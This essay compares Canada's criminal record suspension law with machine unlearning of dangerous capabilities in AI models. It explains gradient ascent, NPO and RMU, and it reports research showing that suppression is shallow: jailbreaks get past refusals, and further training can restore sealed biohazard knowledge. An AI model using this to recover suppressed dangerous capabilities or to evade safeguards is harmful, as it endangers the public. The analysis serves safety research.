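# Sealing or erasing: Canada's record suspension as a model for unlearning dangerous capabilities in AI models

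## Criminal records, model weights and the difference between sealing and erasing

In Canada, a record suspension (called a pardon before 2012) removes a criminal conviction from the files that ordinary background checks search, but does not destroy the record. Machine unlearning is a loose term for methods that try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained AI model, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of these methods also leave the knowledge in the model and only stop the model from showing it, and further training can bring it back.

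Record suspension and machine unlearning both deal with information that can do harm but may still have legitimate uses, and destroying it causes other problems or is unwanted. An old conviction can keep someone out of work long after the sentence is over, but an organisation that looks after children may have good reason to know about it. A model that has learned enough chemistry to help design a medicine may also have learned enough to help design a poison, and removing the second ability can damage the first.

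A conviction record mostly hurts the person it describes, and Canada suspends it largely for that person's benefit, whereas developers suppress a dangerous capability to protect other people. The Canadian regime is therefore at best a candidate model for unlearning. Canadian law has had to settle who orders a conviction sealed, who may see the sealed record, and what undoes the seal. The proposal to test is that these questions are also useful to ask about a sealed capability.

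### Conviction records and who checks them

Nearly four million Canadians have a criminal record, according to a government figure that the Canadian think tank Cardus cites in *Humanizing Criminal Records*. For most purposes, "a record" means a file in the National Repository of Criminal Records, which is run by the federal police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP's *Dissemination of Criminal Record Information policy*, in force since November 2024, lists what the repository holds: details of each person's criminal record, a summary of personal and offence information, and an index of names for quick searching, with fingerprints to support them. Police forces access the repository through a shared system, the Canadian Police Information Centre (CPIC). Courts and local police also keep their own files.

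Most people meet this system when somebody asks them for a record check. According to the RCMP's *Why get a criminal record check*, the usual reasons include a job, volunteer work, adoption, immigration, foreign travel and a change of name, and each organisation decides which kind of check it wants. In a name-based check, the police search the active files for the applicant's name and date of birth, and may ask for fingerprints if they find a possible match. A vulnerable sector check, for people seeking positions of trust over children or other vulnerable people, can also reveal some suspended convictions, chiefly those for sexual offences.

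Canadian criminal law also sorts offences by seriousness, which affects how long a person must wait before applying for a record suspension and how a new conviction ends the suspension. Summary offences are the less serious ones. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal offences*, a judge hears these cases in provincial court, and the accused usually gets a notice to appear instead of being arrested. Under the *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985), the maximum penalty is a fine of $5,000, imprisonment for two years less a day, or both, unless another provision sets a different penalty. Indictable offences are more serious and follow more involved procedures. For hybrid offences, the prosecutor chooses between the two routes.

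### Suspension and expungement

Under the *Criminal Records Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985), the Parole Board of Canada can order a record suspension, which requires federal bodies to keep the judicial record of a conviction "separate and apart from other criminal records". A suspension does not erase the conviction (Parole Board of Canada, *What is a record suspension?*, 2018), and the record goes back into the CPIC database if the Board revokes the suspension or the suspension ceases to have effect by law.

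Expungement is the destruction or permanent removal of a conviction record from federal databases. Canada reserves it for historically unjust convictions for conduct that would be lawful today. The law then treats the person as never convicted, according to the Parole Board of Canada's *What is Expungement?* (2023).

The Parole Board of Canada received 17,072 applications for pardons and record suspensions in the fiscal year 2024-2025, according to its *2024-2025 Report to Parliament* (2025). It processed most of them as pardons under older versions of the Act, because in 2020 the Federal Court struck down the retroactive use of later amendments. In both cases, the Board says that officials set the record apart and have not "deleted/purged" it.

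The RCMP seals some criminal records and destroys others. Its rules for young offenders, summarised in *Managing criminal records*, include both treatments. If a young person commits a summary offence, the RCMP destroys the record three years after the sentence ends. If the offence is indictable, it seals the record after five years. A new offence can push either date back. The RCMP presumably keeps the record of the graver offence because somebody may need to know about it later. With dangerous capabilities in an AI model, by contrast, the case for keeping the knowledge anywhere, even sealed, weakens as the weapon gets worse.

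Canadian agencies have long referred to reactivating sealed criminal records, which would be impossible if the records had been erased. On an archived page, the RCMP's *Pardon and Purge Services* unit said it "seals or reactivates" criminal records. In a more recent application guide, the Parole Board of Canada warns applicants that a new conviction may lead to "reactivation".

### Weights, training and dangerous capabilities

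What a language model does depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training program sets them by having the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, comparing the prediction with the actual word, and adjusting the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions or handle a specialist subject, and the same procedure can suppress a capability or restore one.

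A capability counts as dangerous when it gives people real help towards serious harm. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, gave the example of a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, discusses the order at length, and much of what follows draws on that paper. Such models are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can do good or harm. One of the paper's examples is a model that proposes molecules for new drugs. Its whole purpose is arguably to reduce the expertise that the work requires, which could help someone with harmful aims just as much.

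How far a developer can control such a model depends on who has the weights. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and can filter both the requests users send and the model's outputs. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, but the download doesn't include these filters. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open-weight model would have to add such safeguards to their own systems. Developers who don't want the safeguards can leave them out.

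The RCMP can use a person's fingerprint number to find their criminal record and move or destroy it. A model's weights contain no equivalent file. Each training example slightly changes many weights, each weight takes part in many computations, and later examples change the same weights again, so researchers cannot cleanly find and delete the trace of one document. They can remove a document from the training data, where it is still a separate item, but they have to do so before training.

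A further difficulty is that a model also holds information that no training document states. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which the model can derive. In their example, one training sentence mentions that Carlos will attend a party at Susan's home on Thursday, and another gives her city as Philadelphia. A model may then be able to place Carlos in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no sentence in the data says he will be there. Capabilities are a more extreme and complicated case. Knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule may come from thousands of pages of harmless chemistry, in which case there is no harmful page to find.

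### Removal and suppression

The word "unlearning" covers two aims that people often confuse. The older one is removal, which for Bogen and colleagues means taking the influence of particular training data out of a model. It comes from European privacy law, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Researchers asked whether a company could comply without discarding a whole model or paying to train a new one. The newer aim is suppression, which arrived with models that generate text and images. It targets what the model produces, regardless of what the weights may hold.

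The surest way to remove unwanted items from a model is to take them out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard, though Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models because the developer discards all the earlier training. Some cheaper methods arrange the original training so that a deletion forces the developer to repeat only part of it. Others adjust the existing weights, with a mathematical argument that the result resembles a retrained model. But most of these methods were developed for simpler systems, such as classifiers that label pictures, and do not carry over easily to large generative models.

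To suppress unwanted answers in a finished model, a developer can make them less likely by changing the weights, through more training or direct editing, or can leave the weights alone and filter requests and answers. Suppression costs far less than retraining and can target a broad ability as well as particular documents, but it does not guarantee that the model can never produce the unwanted content. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it should be called unlearning at all, and think it is closer to alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

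They list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Two bear directly on the comparison with criminal records.

Suppression does not replace removal. The information may still be in the weights and may still affect what the model does, so a model that had merely stopped repeating certain data would probably not satisfy a law that required its removal. Other laws might accept suppression. Bogen and colleagues draw a legal parallel to a 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which Google had to keep certain results out of searches on a person's name in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. This is quite close to what a record suspension does.

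Sealing and erasing are hard to tell apart from outside. An ordinary CPIC search reveals neither a suspended conviction nor its suspension, so an employer sees the same result as for someone with no convictions. Researchers usually test unlearning in much the same way, by asking the model questions and counting how often the unwanted knowledge appears. A model can do well on such a test even if the knowledge is still there.

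The opposite mismatch is that a model may still produce output similar to the data that was removed. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, some of which show him, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A developer could delete more data, but it is hard to know where to stop. Removing one paper on toxins may achieve very little, while removing all of high school chemistry would make the model much less useful. Users can also supply the missing information in a request, and the model may then reason about it as though it had never been absent.

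The legal comparison starts to weaken here, because a model can sometimes reconstruct what its developers left out of the training data. When the RCMP destroys a conviction record, nobody can reconstruct it from the other files in the repository, since one person's theft conviction does not follow from anybody else's. For dangerous capabilities, then, removal has to mean that the weights do not hold the knowledge, and leaving documents out of training may or may not achieve this.

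### The parts to compare

A record suspension has five parts that may have counterparts in an AI model. The first is the order to seal the record, which only the Parole Board can make, normally after inquiring into the applicant's conduct. Its closest counterpart is a developer's decision to suppress a capability. The second is separation, which removes the record from the files that ordinary checks search, much as suppression removes knowledge from a model's ordinary answers.

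A record suspension has exceptions, the best known of which is the vulnerable sector check. A hosted model could in principle have exceptions too, if its provider let only some users past the seal. In Canada, a suspension ends when the Board revokes it or when it ceases automatically, for example after a new conviction for an indictable offence. Further training can end a model's seal, even if the training has nothing to do with the sealed subject. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which researchers restored a model's suppressed knowledge of biological hazards by training it on harmless, unrelated material.

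The last part of the comparison is the custodian, the party that holds the record or the weights and decides who may use them. Canadian law provides for a custodian. Under the June 2024 text of the Act from the Department of Justice Canada, the minister responsible for public safety can order anyone who holds the judicial record of a suspended conviction to hand it over to the head of the RCMP. The provider of a hosted model has a roughly similar role because it holds the weights and can refuse access to them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them also becomes a custodian and can undo the seal.

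## How a Canadian record suspension is granted and what it separates

The Parole Board has to order the seal before the RCMP can act as custodian of a sealed conviction record. Section 2.1 of the *Criminal Records Act* gives the Board "exclusive jurisdiction and absolute discretion" to order, refuse or revoke a record suspension. One Board member normally decides, although the chairperson can assign a larger panel. The decision depends largely on how the applicant has behaved over many years. A developer deciding whether to suppress a dangerous capability has no such history and has to rely on what the capability might do, usually before anyone has misused it.

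### Who can apply, and when

A person must apply for a record suspension and can do so only after a waiting period. In the June 2024 text of the Act from the Department of Justice Canada, the wait is five years for a summary offence and ten years for an offence prosecuted by indictment. A hybrid offence can be prosecuted either way, so the prosecutor's choice can double the wait for the same conduct.

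The waiting period begins only when the whole sentence has ended, including any prison term, probation and fine. Many prisoners are released early and serve the rest of their sentence under supervision in the community, but section 4.3 starts the waiting period on the day the full sentence expires. An unpaid fine also delays the start, so someone who finishes probation and then takes four more years to pay a $300 fine has to wait four years longer to apply.

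The Act bars some people from applying. Schedule 1 lists sexual offences involving children, such as luring a child and sexual interference with a person under 16. A person convicted of one of these offences can apply only after satisfying the Board that the victim did not depend on them, that they held no position of trust or authority over the victim, that they used no violence, intimidation or coercion, and that they were less than five years older than the victim. The Act also excludes anyone with more than three convictions by indictment that each brought a prison sentence of two years or more.

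These exclusions leave the gravest convictions in Canada's open files, presumably because a suspension benefits the offender and other people may be safer if they know about the conviction. A model developer, however, has most reason to seal the gravest capabilities, because the knowledge itself is dangerous. Schedule 1 is therefore a poor template for deciding what to suppress, though a developer might well keep a list of capabilities too dangerous to leave in a model even if sealed.

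For simple possession of cannabis, which Canada legalised in October 2018, the Act leaves the Board almost no discretion. People with no other convictions can apply as soon as their sentence ends, free of charge, even if they never paid the fine. Board employees handle these applications and must order the suspension if the applicant meets the conditions.

### What the Board has to decide

An applicant with a summary conviction must have shown good conduct during the waiting period, with no new conviction under a federal law. Good conduct means more than a clean record, and the Board looks into how the applicant has behaved since the conviction.

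For an indictable offence, the Board must also be satisfied that a suspension would bring the applicant a "measurable benefit", would help them stay rehabilitated and law-abiding, and would not damage the reputation of the justice system. The applicant has to prove the first two, which according to the Parole Board of Canada means describing clearly how a suspension would help. The Board may consider how serious the offence was, how long it went on, the circumstances in which the applicant committed it, and the rest of their criminal history when it assesses the third.

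If the Board intends to refuse, it has to tell the applicant in writing and consider any reply. The applicant can ask to make their case at a hearing, but the Board decides whether to hold one. After a refusal, the applicant must wait a year before applying again.

Most of these tests concern the applicant's life, but a capability has no applicant, and suppressing it is not a reward for good behaviour. A developer could still borrow parts of the procedure, such as naming the person who decides and publishing the tests in advance. Before suppressing a capability, the developer could also hear objections from people who need it for legitimate work, much as the Board hears an applicant before refusing a record suspension.

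### One application from sentence to order

In an invented case, a woman steals from a shop in January 2018. It is her first offence, and the prosecutor treats it as a summary offence. On 12 March 2018, a judge fines her $500 and places her on probation for a year. She pays the fine in June, and her probation ends on 12 March 2019. Her sentence is then complete, and the five-year wait begins.

She can apply from 12 March 2024. She sends her documents and the $50 fee in April, and the Board accepts the application as complete on 1 May. The Board aims to process summary cases within six months of acceptance, in this case by 1 November. It checks that she has been of good conduct and has no new conviction, and orders the suspension on 15 October 2024, more than six and a half years after the sentence.

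If she had not paid the fine until 1 September 2020, she could not have applied until 1 September 2025. If the prosecutor had proceeded by indictment, she could not have applied until 12 March 2029, and she would also have had to show a measurable benefit from the suspension.

During those years, an employer who asks for an ordinary record check can learn of her theft. The waiting period gives her time to show that the conviction is no longer much of a guide to her character. A similar wait would make no sense for a dangerous capability, because a developer needs to suppress it before releasing the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model before the capability is suppressed keeps a copy in which it is still accessible.

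### What the order changes

Under section 2.3, a record suspension is evidence that the Board found the applicant to be of good conduct and that the conviction "should no longer reflect adversely on the applicant's character". Besides separating the record, it lifts disqualifications that federal law attaches to the conviction. The Parole Board's examples are being barred from contracting with the federal government and being ineligible for Canadian citizenship.

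A record suspension does not lift court orders that ban a person from having weapons or driving, or orders that keep a sex offender away from children. It also does not end a duty to report to the sex offender registry. The Act thus separates who may see a conviction from what the convicted person may do. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model can suppress a capability in the weights and still filter requests in case the suppression fails.

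Section 6 lets the minister move the record to the RCMP and forbids federal departments and agencies to disclose the record, the fact of the conviction or even the record's existence without the minister's approval. The rule covers existence because an official who answered "I cannot tell you about that record" would reveal that there is one. Similarly, if a language model refuses every question about a certain toxin, a user may reasonably suspect that it contains information about it. The model would reveal less by answering as though it had never been trained on the subject. The non-disclosure rule has exceptions, including one for vulnerable sector checks, and it binds only federal bodies.

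Section 8 bars certain employers from using a job application form with a question that, by its terms, requires the applicant to disclose a suspended conviction. The rule covers federal departments, government-owned Crown corporations, the Canadian Forces, and businesses under federal authority, such as banks and airlines. Breaking it is a summary offence. Most shops and restaurants fall under provincial law, which can be looser. Matthew Oleynik, an Ontario lawyer, notes in *Pardon Me?* (*McGill Law Journal*, 2026) that Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits most discrimination over pardoned offences but does not stop an employer from asking about them.

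All these protections are duties the law places on people. Officials move the record without changing its contents, and it stays sealed because the people who hold it obey the law. Suppressing knowledge by changing a model's weights is different because the developer alters the thing that holds the knowledge. This can work even on a user who doesn't know of any rule, but it doesn't protect against someone who can change the weights back.

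### The conviction still exists

Canadian courts have had to decide whether a pardoned person may act as though the conviction never happened. The leading case concerns Richard Therrien, who received a one-year prison sentence in 1970 for unlawfully helping four members of the Front de libération du Québec, a militant separatist group. He later practised law for twenty years and received a pardon in 1987. When he applied to become a judge in 1991 and 1993, he disclosed the convictions and the pardon, and the selection committees rejected him because of his record. In his last application he mentioned neither, and in 1996 he became a judge of the Court of Québec. A senior judge of that court learned of his convictions within weeks.

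In *Therrien (Re)*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2001) upheld the recommendation to remove Judge Therrien from office. The Court held that his pardon did not entitle him to answer "no" when the committee asked whether he had ever been in trouble with the law. A pardon does not wipe out the conviction retroactively, but it "expunges consequences for the future", and others must not make the person suffer for the conviction in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. The Court based its decision on his silence rather than on the conviction itself.

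Therrien was pardoned under the 1970 version of the Act, which provided that a pardon "vacates the conviction". This is much stronger language than "separate and apart", yet the Court still found that the conviction had survived. Oleynik argues that the Court departed from what Parliament meant. The Act grew out of a 1969 report by a government committee, which wanted courts and the public to treat a pardoned conviction as though it had "never occurred". He describes the later wording as part of a long weakening of the pardon, which included Parliament renaming it a record suspension in 2012. The wording changed well before the name did, since an old version of the Act from the Department of Justice Canada shows that the "separate and apart" rule was already in force in December 2002.

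In *Montréal (Ville) c. Québec* (2008), seven years after *Therrien*, the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide how an employer may use a person's past offence when a pardon has not erased it. The Montréal police had refused in 1995 to hire a woman known as S.N., who had pleaded guilty to shoplifting as a young woman and received a conditional discharge, which is a finding of guilt without a conviction. The Court treated her as having a pardon under Quebec's human rights charter. Its reasoning therefore bears on suspended convictions, although S.N. had no conviction to suspend.

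S.N. won and kept her award of $5,000 in damages. The majority held that the police could not reject her merely because of the finding of guilt. They could consider what she had done, because forbidding this "would also erase the past, which is not the case" (judgment quoted in York University's *Pardoned Offences and Moral Character in Montréal (City) v Quebec*, 2008). But they also had to take the pardon into account and look for evidence that she was unfit for the job. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the Court found that the police had made "no real inquiry" of this kind.

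The Court thus distinguished between a finding of guilt and the events behind it. A pardon limits how an employer may use the finding, but the employer may still learn what happened from witnesses and old newspapers. Latent information creates a similar problem in a model, which may infer a suppressed instruction from ordinary facts.

Oleynik's main subject is what a judge may do with pardoned offences when sentencing someone for a new crime. In 1977 the Ontario Court of Appeal heard the case of a man named Spring, who had tried to defraud his car insurer and already had a pardon for another offence. The court treated him as a first offender because the statute gave it "this direction". A commercial law report misprinted the phrase as "this discretion", which changed a duty to treat such a person as a first offender into a choice. More than a dozen reference works repeated the error, including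 a handbook that a judges' association prepared for provincial courts.

Oleynik found the typed judgment in the Archives of Ontario and reproduces it, which leaves little doubt about the wording. He concludes that a judge may not count a pardoned offence against an offender while the pardon is in effect. The misprint could lead to longer prison terms, since some offences, such as impaired driving, carry higher minimum sentences for people with earlier convictions. In 1998, a judge sentencing an impaired driver relied on the misprinted version to consider the driver's three pardoned offences. Oleynik has only a handful of such examples, and nobody knows how many unreported cases there were.

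Oleynik also argues that the error helped to weaken pardons in general, but his evidence for this is thinner, and he warns against overstating the mistake's effect. The Quebec Court of Appeal relied partly on the misprinted case when it considered Therrien's removal. The Supreme Court never cited *Spring* itself, but it drew on academic works that repeated the error.

Since *Therrien*, courts have allowed further uses of pardoned convictions. Oleynik lists decisions that let judges consider them at bail hearings, lawyers question witnesses about them, and professional bodies weigh them when granting licences. A pardon also does not give someone deported from Canada because of a conviction the right to return. The same suspended conviction may therefore count at a bail hearing but not at sentencing.

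This patchwork shows the risk of sealing a capability by rule alone, for instance by keeping a full version of a model and telling staff when they may use it. Someone has to decide whether the seal applies in each new situation, and staff may follow a mistaken version of the rule for decades. Changing the weights avoids this weakness because the model's behaviour does not depend on anyone reading a rule correctly.

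### Old rules for old offences

In 2010 and 2012 Parliament made suspensions harder to get. Before then, applicants had to wait three years for a summary offence and five for an indictable one, and the Board had to pardon a summary offence if the applicant had stayed free of convictions. The amendments lengthened the waits and, for indictable offences, added the tests of measurable benefit and the repute of justice. They also applied to people who had offended before the amendments.

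The Federal Court's *P.H. v. Attorney General of Canada* (2020) dealt with one of these people, a Quebec man who committed a sexual assault in June 2009. The new rules moved the earliest date he could apply from January 2018 to January 2023. Courts in British Columbia and Ontario had already rejected the retroactive rules, so the Board was applying the old version of the Act to residents of those provinces and the new version to everyone else.

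The federal government agreed with P.H., but the judge still examined the question herself. The answer depended on whether a criminal record is a form of punishment. She accepted the British Columbia court's findings about the harm a record does, including the government's own expert's admission that it makes work harder to find, with further effects on marriage and family life. Canada's constitution forbids punishing someone twice for an offence, and entitles an offender to the lighter punishment if the law changes between the offence and the sentence. The judge held that the retroactive rules violated both protections and struck them down. The longer waits still apply to later offences.

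The Board now applies the eligibility rules that were in force when the applicant committed their first offence. Two people who apply on the same day for the same crime can therefore face different waiting periods and tests. A developer has no comparable duty to keep applying old rules to a capability, so if testing shows that a seal is weak, the provider of a hosted model can strengthen it for all users at once.

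The Board received 17,072 applications in 2024-2025. It accepted 12,130 as eligible and complete, rejected 3,559 at screening, and had yet to process the rest. It returned most of the rejected applications because of faults such as missing documents or payments. The older rules still govern most accepted applications and decisions.

| | Accepted, indictable | Accepted, summary | Ordered or granted | Refused |
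|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Record suspensions (current rules) | 141 | 2,621 | 2,333 | 68 |
| Pardons (older rules) | 5,959 | 3,409 | 8,926 | 237 |

The decisions include some applications from earlier years, and the 2,333 suspensions exclude those for cannabis possession alone. Under both sets of rules, the Board refused less than 3% of the cases it decided. The waiting periods and the screening stop many people before a Board member considers their conduct, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the tests are easy. The ten-year wait also explains why there are few indictable cases under the current rules. Someone who committed a first offence after March 2012 could have become eligible only in the last few years.

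The fee has probably also kept people from applying. It rose to $631 under the 2012 changes and fell to $50 in January 2022. Applications rose from 9,140 in 2020-2021 to 16,121 in 2022-2023, although the Board also attributes the increase to the growing number of people who have become eligible.

### Proposals for automatic expiry

Even the higher number is small compared with the nearly four million Canadians who have a criminal record. Many of them are not yet eligible, but the paperwork may deter others. One proposed remedy is to seal records automatically once enough time has passed.

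The Senate of Canada's *Bill S-258* (2019), introduced by Senator Kim Pate, would have replaced record suspensions with "record expiry". In general, a record would have expired without an application two years after the end of the sentence for a summary offence and five years after it for an indictable one. The Board could have ordered an earlier expiry and later revoked such an order. An expired record would still have existed, and federal bodies would have had to keep it "separate and apart" from other records, as they now do with suspended records. The bill would also have lifted every federal disqualification arising from the conviction, without the exceptions in the present Act.

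A more modest government proposal, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-31* (2021), would have restored the word "pardon" and shortened the waits to five years for indictable offences and three for summary ones, but people would still have had to apply.

Automatic expiry would bring the law somewhat closer to the practice of AI developers, who suppress whole categories of knowledge without waiting for a request. It would also remove much of the case-by-case judgement that distinguishes the Canadian regime. As of June 2024, the Act included neither bill's main changes and still required an application after five or ten years. The Department of Justice Canada's text, current to April 2026, shows that the Act was amended again in October 2025, but the section on the effect of a record suspension has not changed since 2019.

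## How unlearning methods suppress a capability

A model has no file to set aside, so a developer who wants to suppress a capability usually trains the finished model further, against the unwanted material. Most methods start from the trained model, a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject, and a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle well. They produce new weights, with which the model ideally behaves as though it had never seen the forget set and otherwise works as before.

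When someone asks a company to remove their personal data, the forget set is that data. But nobody can list every document that taught a model a dangerous capability, so the developer has to use a sample. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used research papers for biological hazards and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for cyberattacks. They had also collected harmless texts on the same subjects for the retain set, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia articles. Training on such closely related texts risked reteaching the model what it had unlearned.

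Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. According to a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most methods that rely on further training use a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. Some also penalise large departures from the original model. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

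### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the actual next word in a text. Gradient ascent runs this process backwards on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to language models as a cheap way to remove memorised private data. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the loss is

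$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a stretch of text in the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, and $y$ for the text that follows it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. A lower loss means the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text.

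This loss has no lower limit. The logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.7, that of 0.01 is about −4.6, and that of 0.0001 is about −9.2. Training therefore keeps pushing just as hard on a passage that the model has already stopped producing. Jang and colleagues found that making a model forget many passages at once did substantial damage, which they could reduce by working through small batches. Zhang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse", in which the model soon produces gibberish on other subjects too. In one of their tests, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that showed when to stop.

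### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent this collapse. They adapted it from preference training, in which a developer shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. NPO uses only the worse answer, which is the text in the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

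The new symbols are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability that the original model gives to the same text, and $\beta$, a positive number that the developer chooses. As the new model's probability approaches zero, the loss also approaches zero, which is the lowest it can go.

The difference from gradient ascent is easiest to see in how hard each method pushes. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the original one, NPO multiplies gradient ascent's push on that example by

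$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 and both methods push equally hard. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 and the push has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still about 0.77 at that point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They combined it with a retain loss and tried to make a Llama 2 model forget 10% of the authors. Of the methods they tested, only this combination achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The model also gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, whereas gradient ascent often led to gibberish.

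TOFU may be too easy a test, however, because researchers first have to teach the model about the invented authors. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoid it in *RepSelect* because, they argue, unlearning may look more durable for recently inserted knowledge than for knowledge from the original training.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, without using the model's answers.

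The developer first draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a list of numbers with a total length of one, and keeps it fixed throughout. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

where $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $n_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer in the model under training, and $c$ is a number that sets how large the target is. The double bars with the small 2s mean squared distance. Training thus pulls the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point, whatever the passage is about.

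The retain loss holds everything else in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the original model's activations at the same layer, $x_r$ is a passage from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $n_r$ is the number of tokens in that passage. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the emphasis on preserving the model. At each step, the training program takes a passage from each set, computes both losses, and adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

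Li and colleagues found that when RMU enlarged the activations on hazardous text, later layers had difficulty processing them. A post on the research forum LessWrong, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, describes this as flooding the model with "junk" and attributes a smaller part of the effect to a deeper change. RMU also removes too much, lowering accuracy in introductory virology and computer security, which is unsurprising because the retain set does not indicate which virology to keep.

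### What researchers use now

As of late 2026, NPO and RMU serve mainly as baselines for newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a mathematical projection to keep unlearning from interfering with the model's other abilities, and reports lower scores on hazardous questions than RMU. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) concentrates unlearning on the informative words in each passage rather than on words such as "the".

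*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit breaking, which is closely related to RMU, as its baseline. Circuit breaking turns the model's activations on hazardous text until they are at right angles to the original ones. The paper also combines it with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model not to produce it.

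RMU has not worked as well on newer models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) measured it with a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained ability. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30. Tuning may be part of the reason, since the best value of $\alpha$ varied widely between models.

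### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training and output filters are more common than unlearning as ways to keep a model from giving dangerous help, and neither is meant to change what the model knows. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. It alters the weights, but Atil and colleagues cite evidence that it leaves the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged. Output filters do not alter the weights.

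Li and colleagues proposed unlearning because users can get past refusals with specially worded requests, called jailbreaks. If the knowledge is gone, a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful. Removing knowledge is a more ambitious aim than refusal, but a method designed to do it may end up only suppressing the knowledge in another way. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that a refusal alone does not show that knowledge has been removed.

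### Why the edits tend to be shallow

These methods can suppress a capability without erasing it partly because their losses don't measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO reward the model for giving certain text a low probability, and RMU rewards it for producing unusual activations. Training can therefore stop as soon as the model behaves differently.

A model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping much of the knowledge behind it. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, researchers suppressed a single internal feature linked to French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. The effect of unlearning can also be closely tied to the wording of the questions used for it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearned models made many errors on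 those questions but far fewer on reworded versions.

Sondej and colleagues offer a second reason, based on where in the model the edits fall. They recorded a model's activations on hazardous text and ranked the directions by how much the activations varied along them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text. When they translated the top directions into words, they got broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and common words such as "the". The specialised material was mostly in directions with little variation.

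They then compared where different kinds of training changed the weights. Four existing unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% of the changes analysed into those top 50 directions, and fine-tuning on hazardous text put 34% there. The unlearning methods were therefore changing directions that the model also needs for ordinary biology and ordinary English, and later training on the same subject would naturally reverse those changes.

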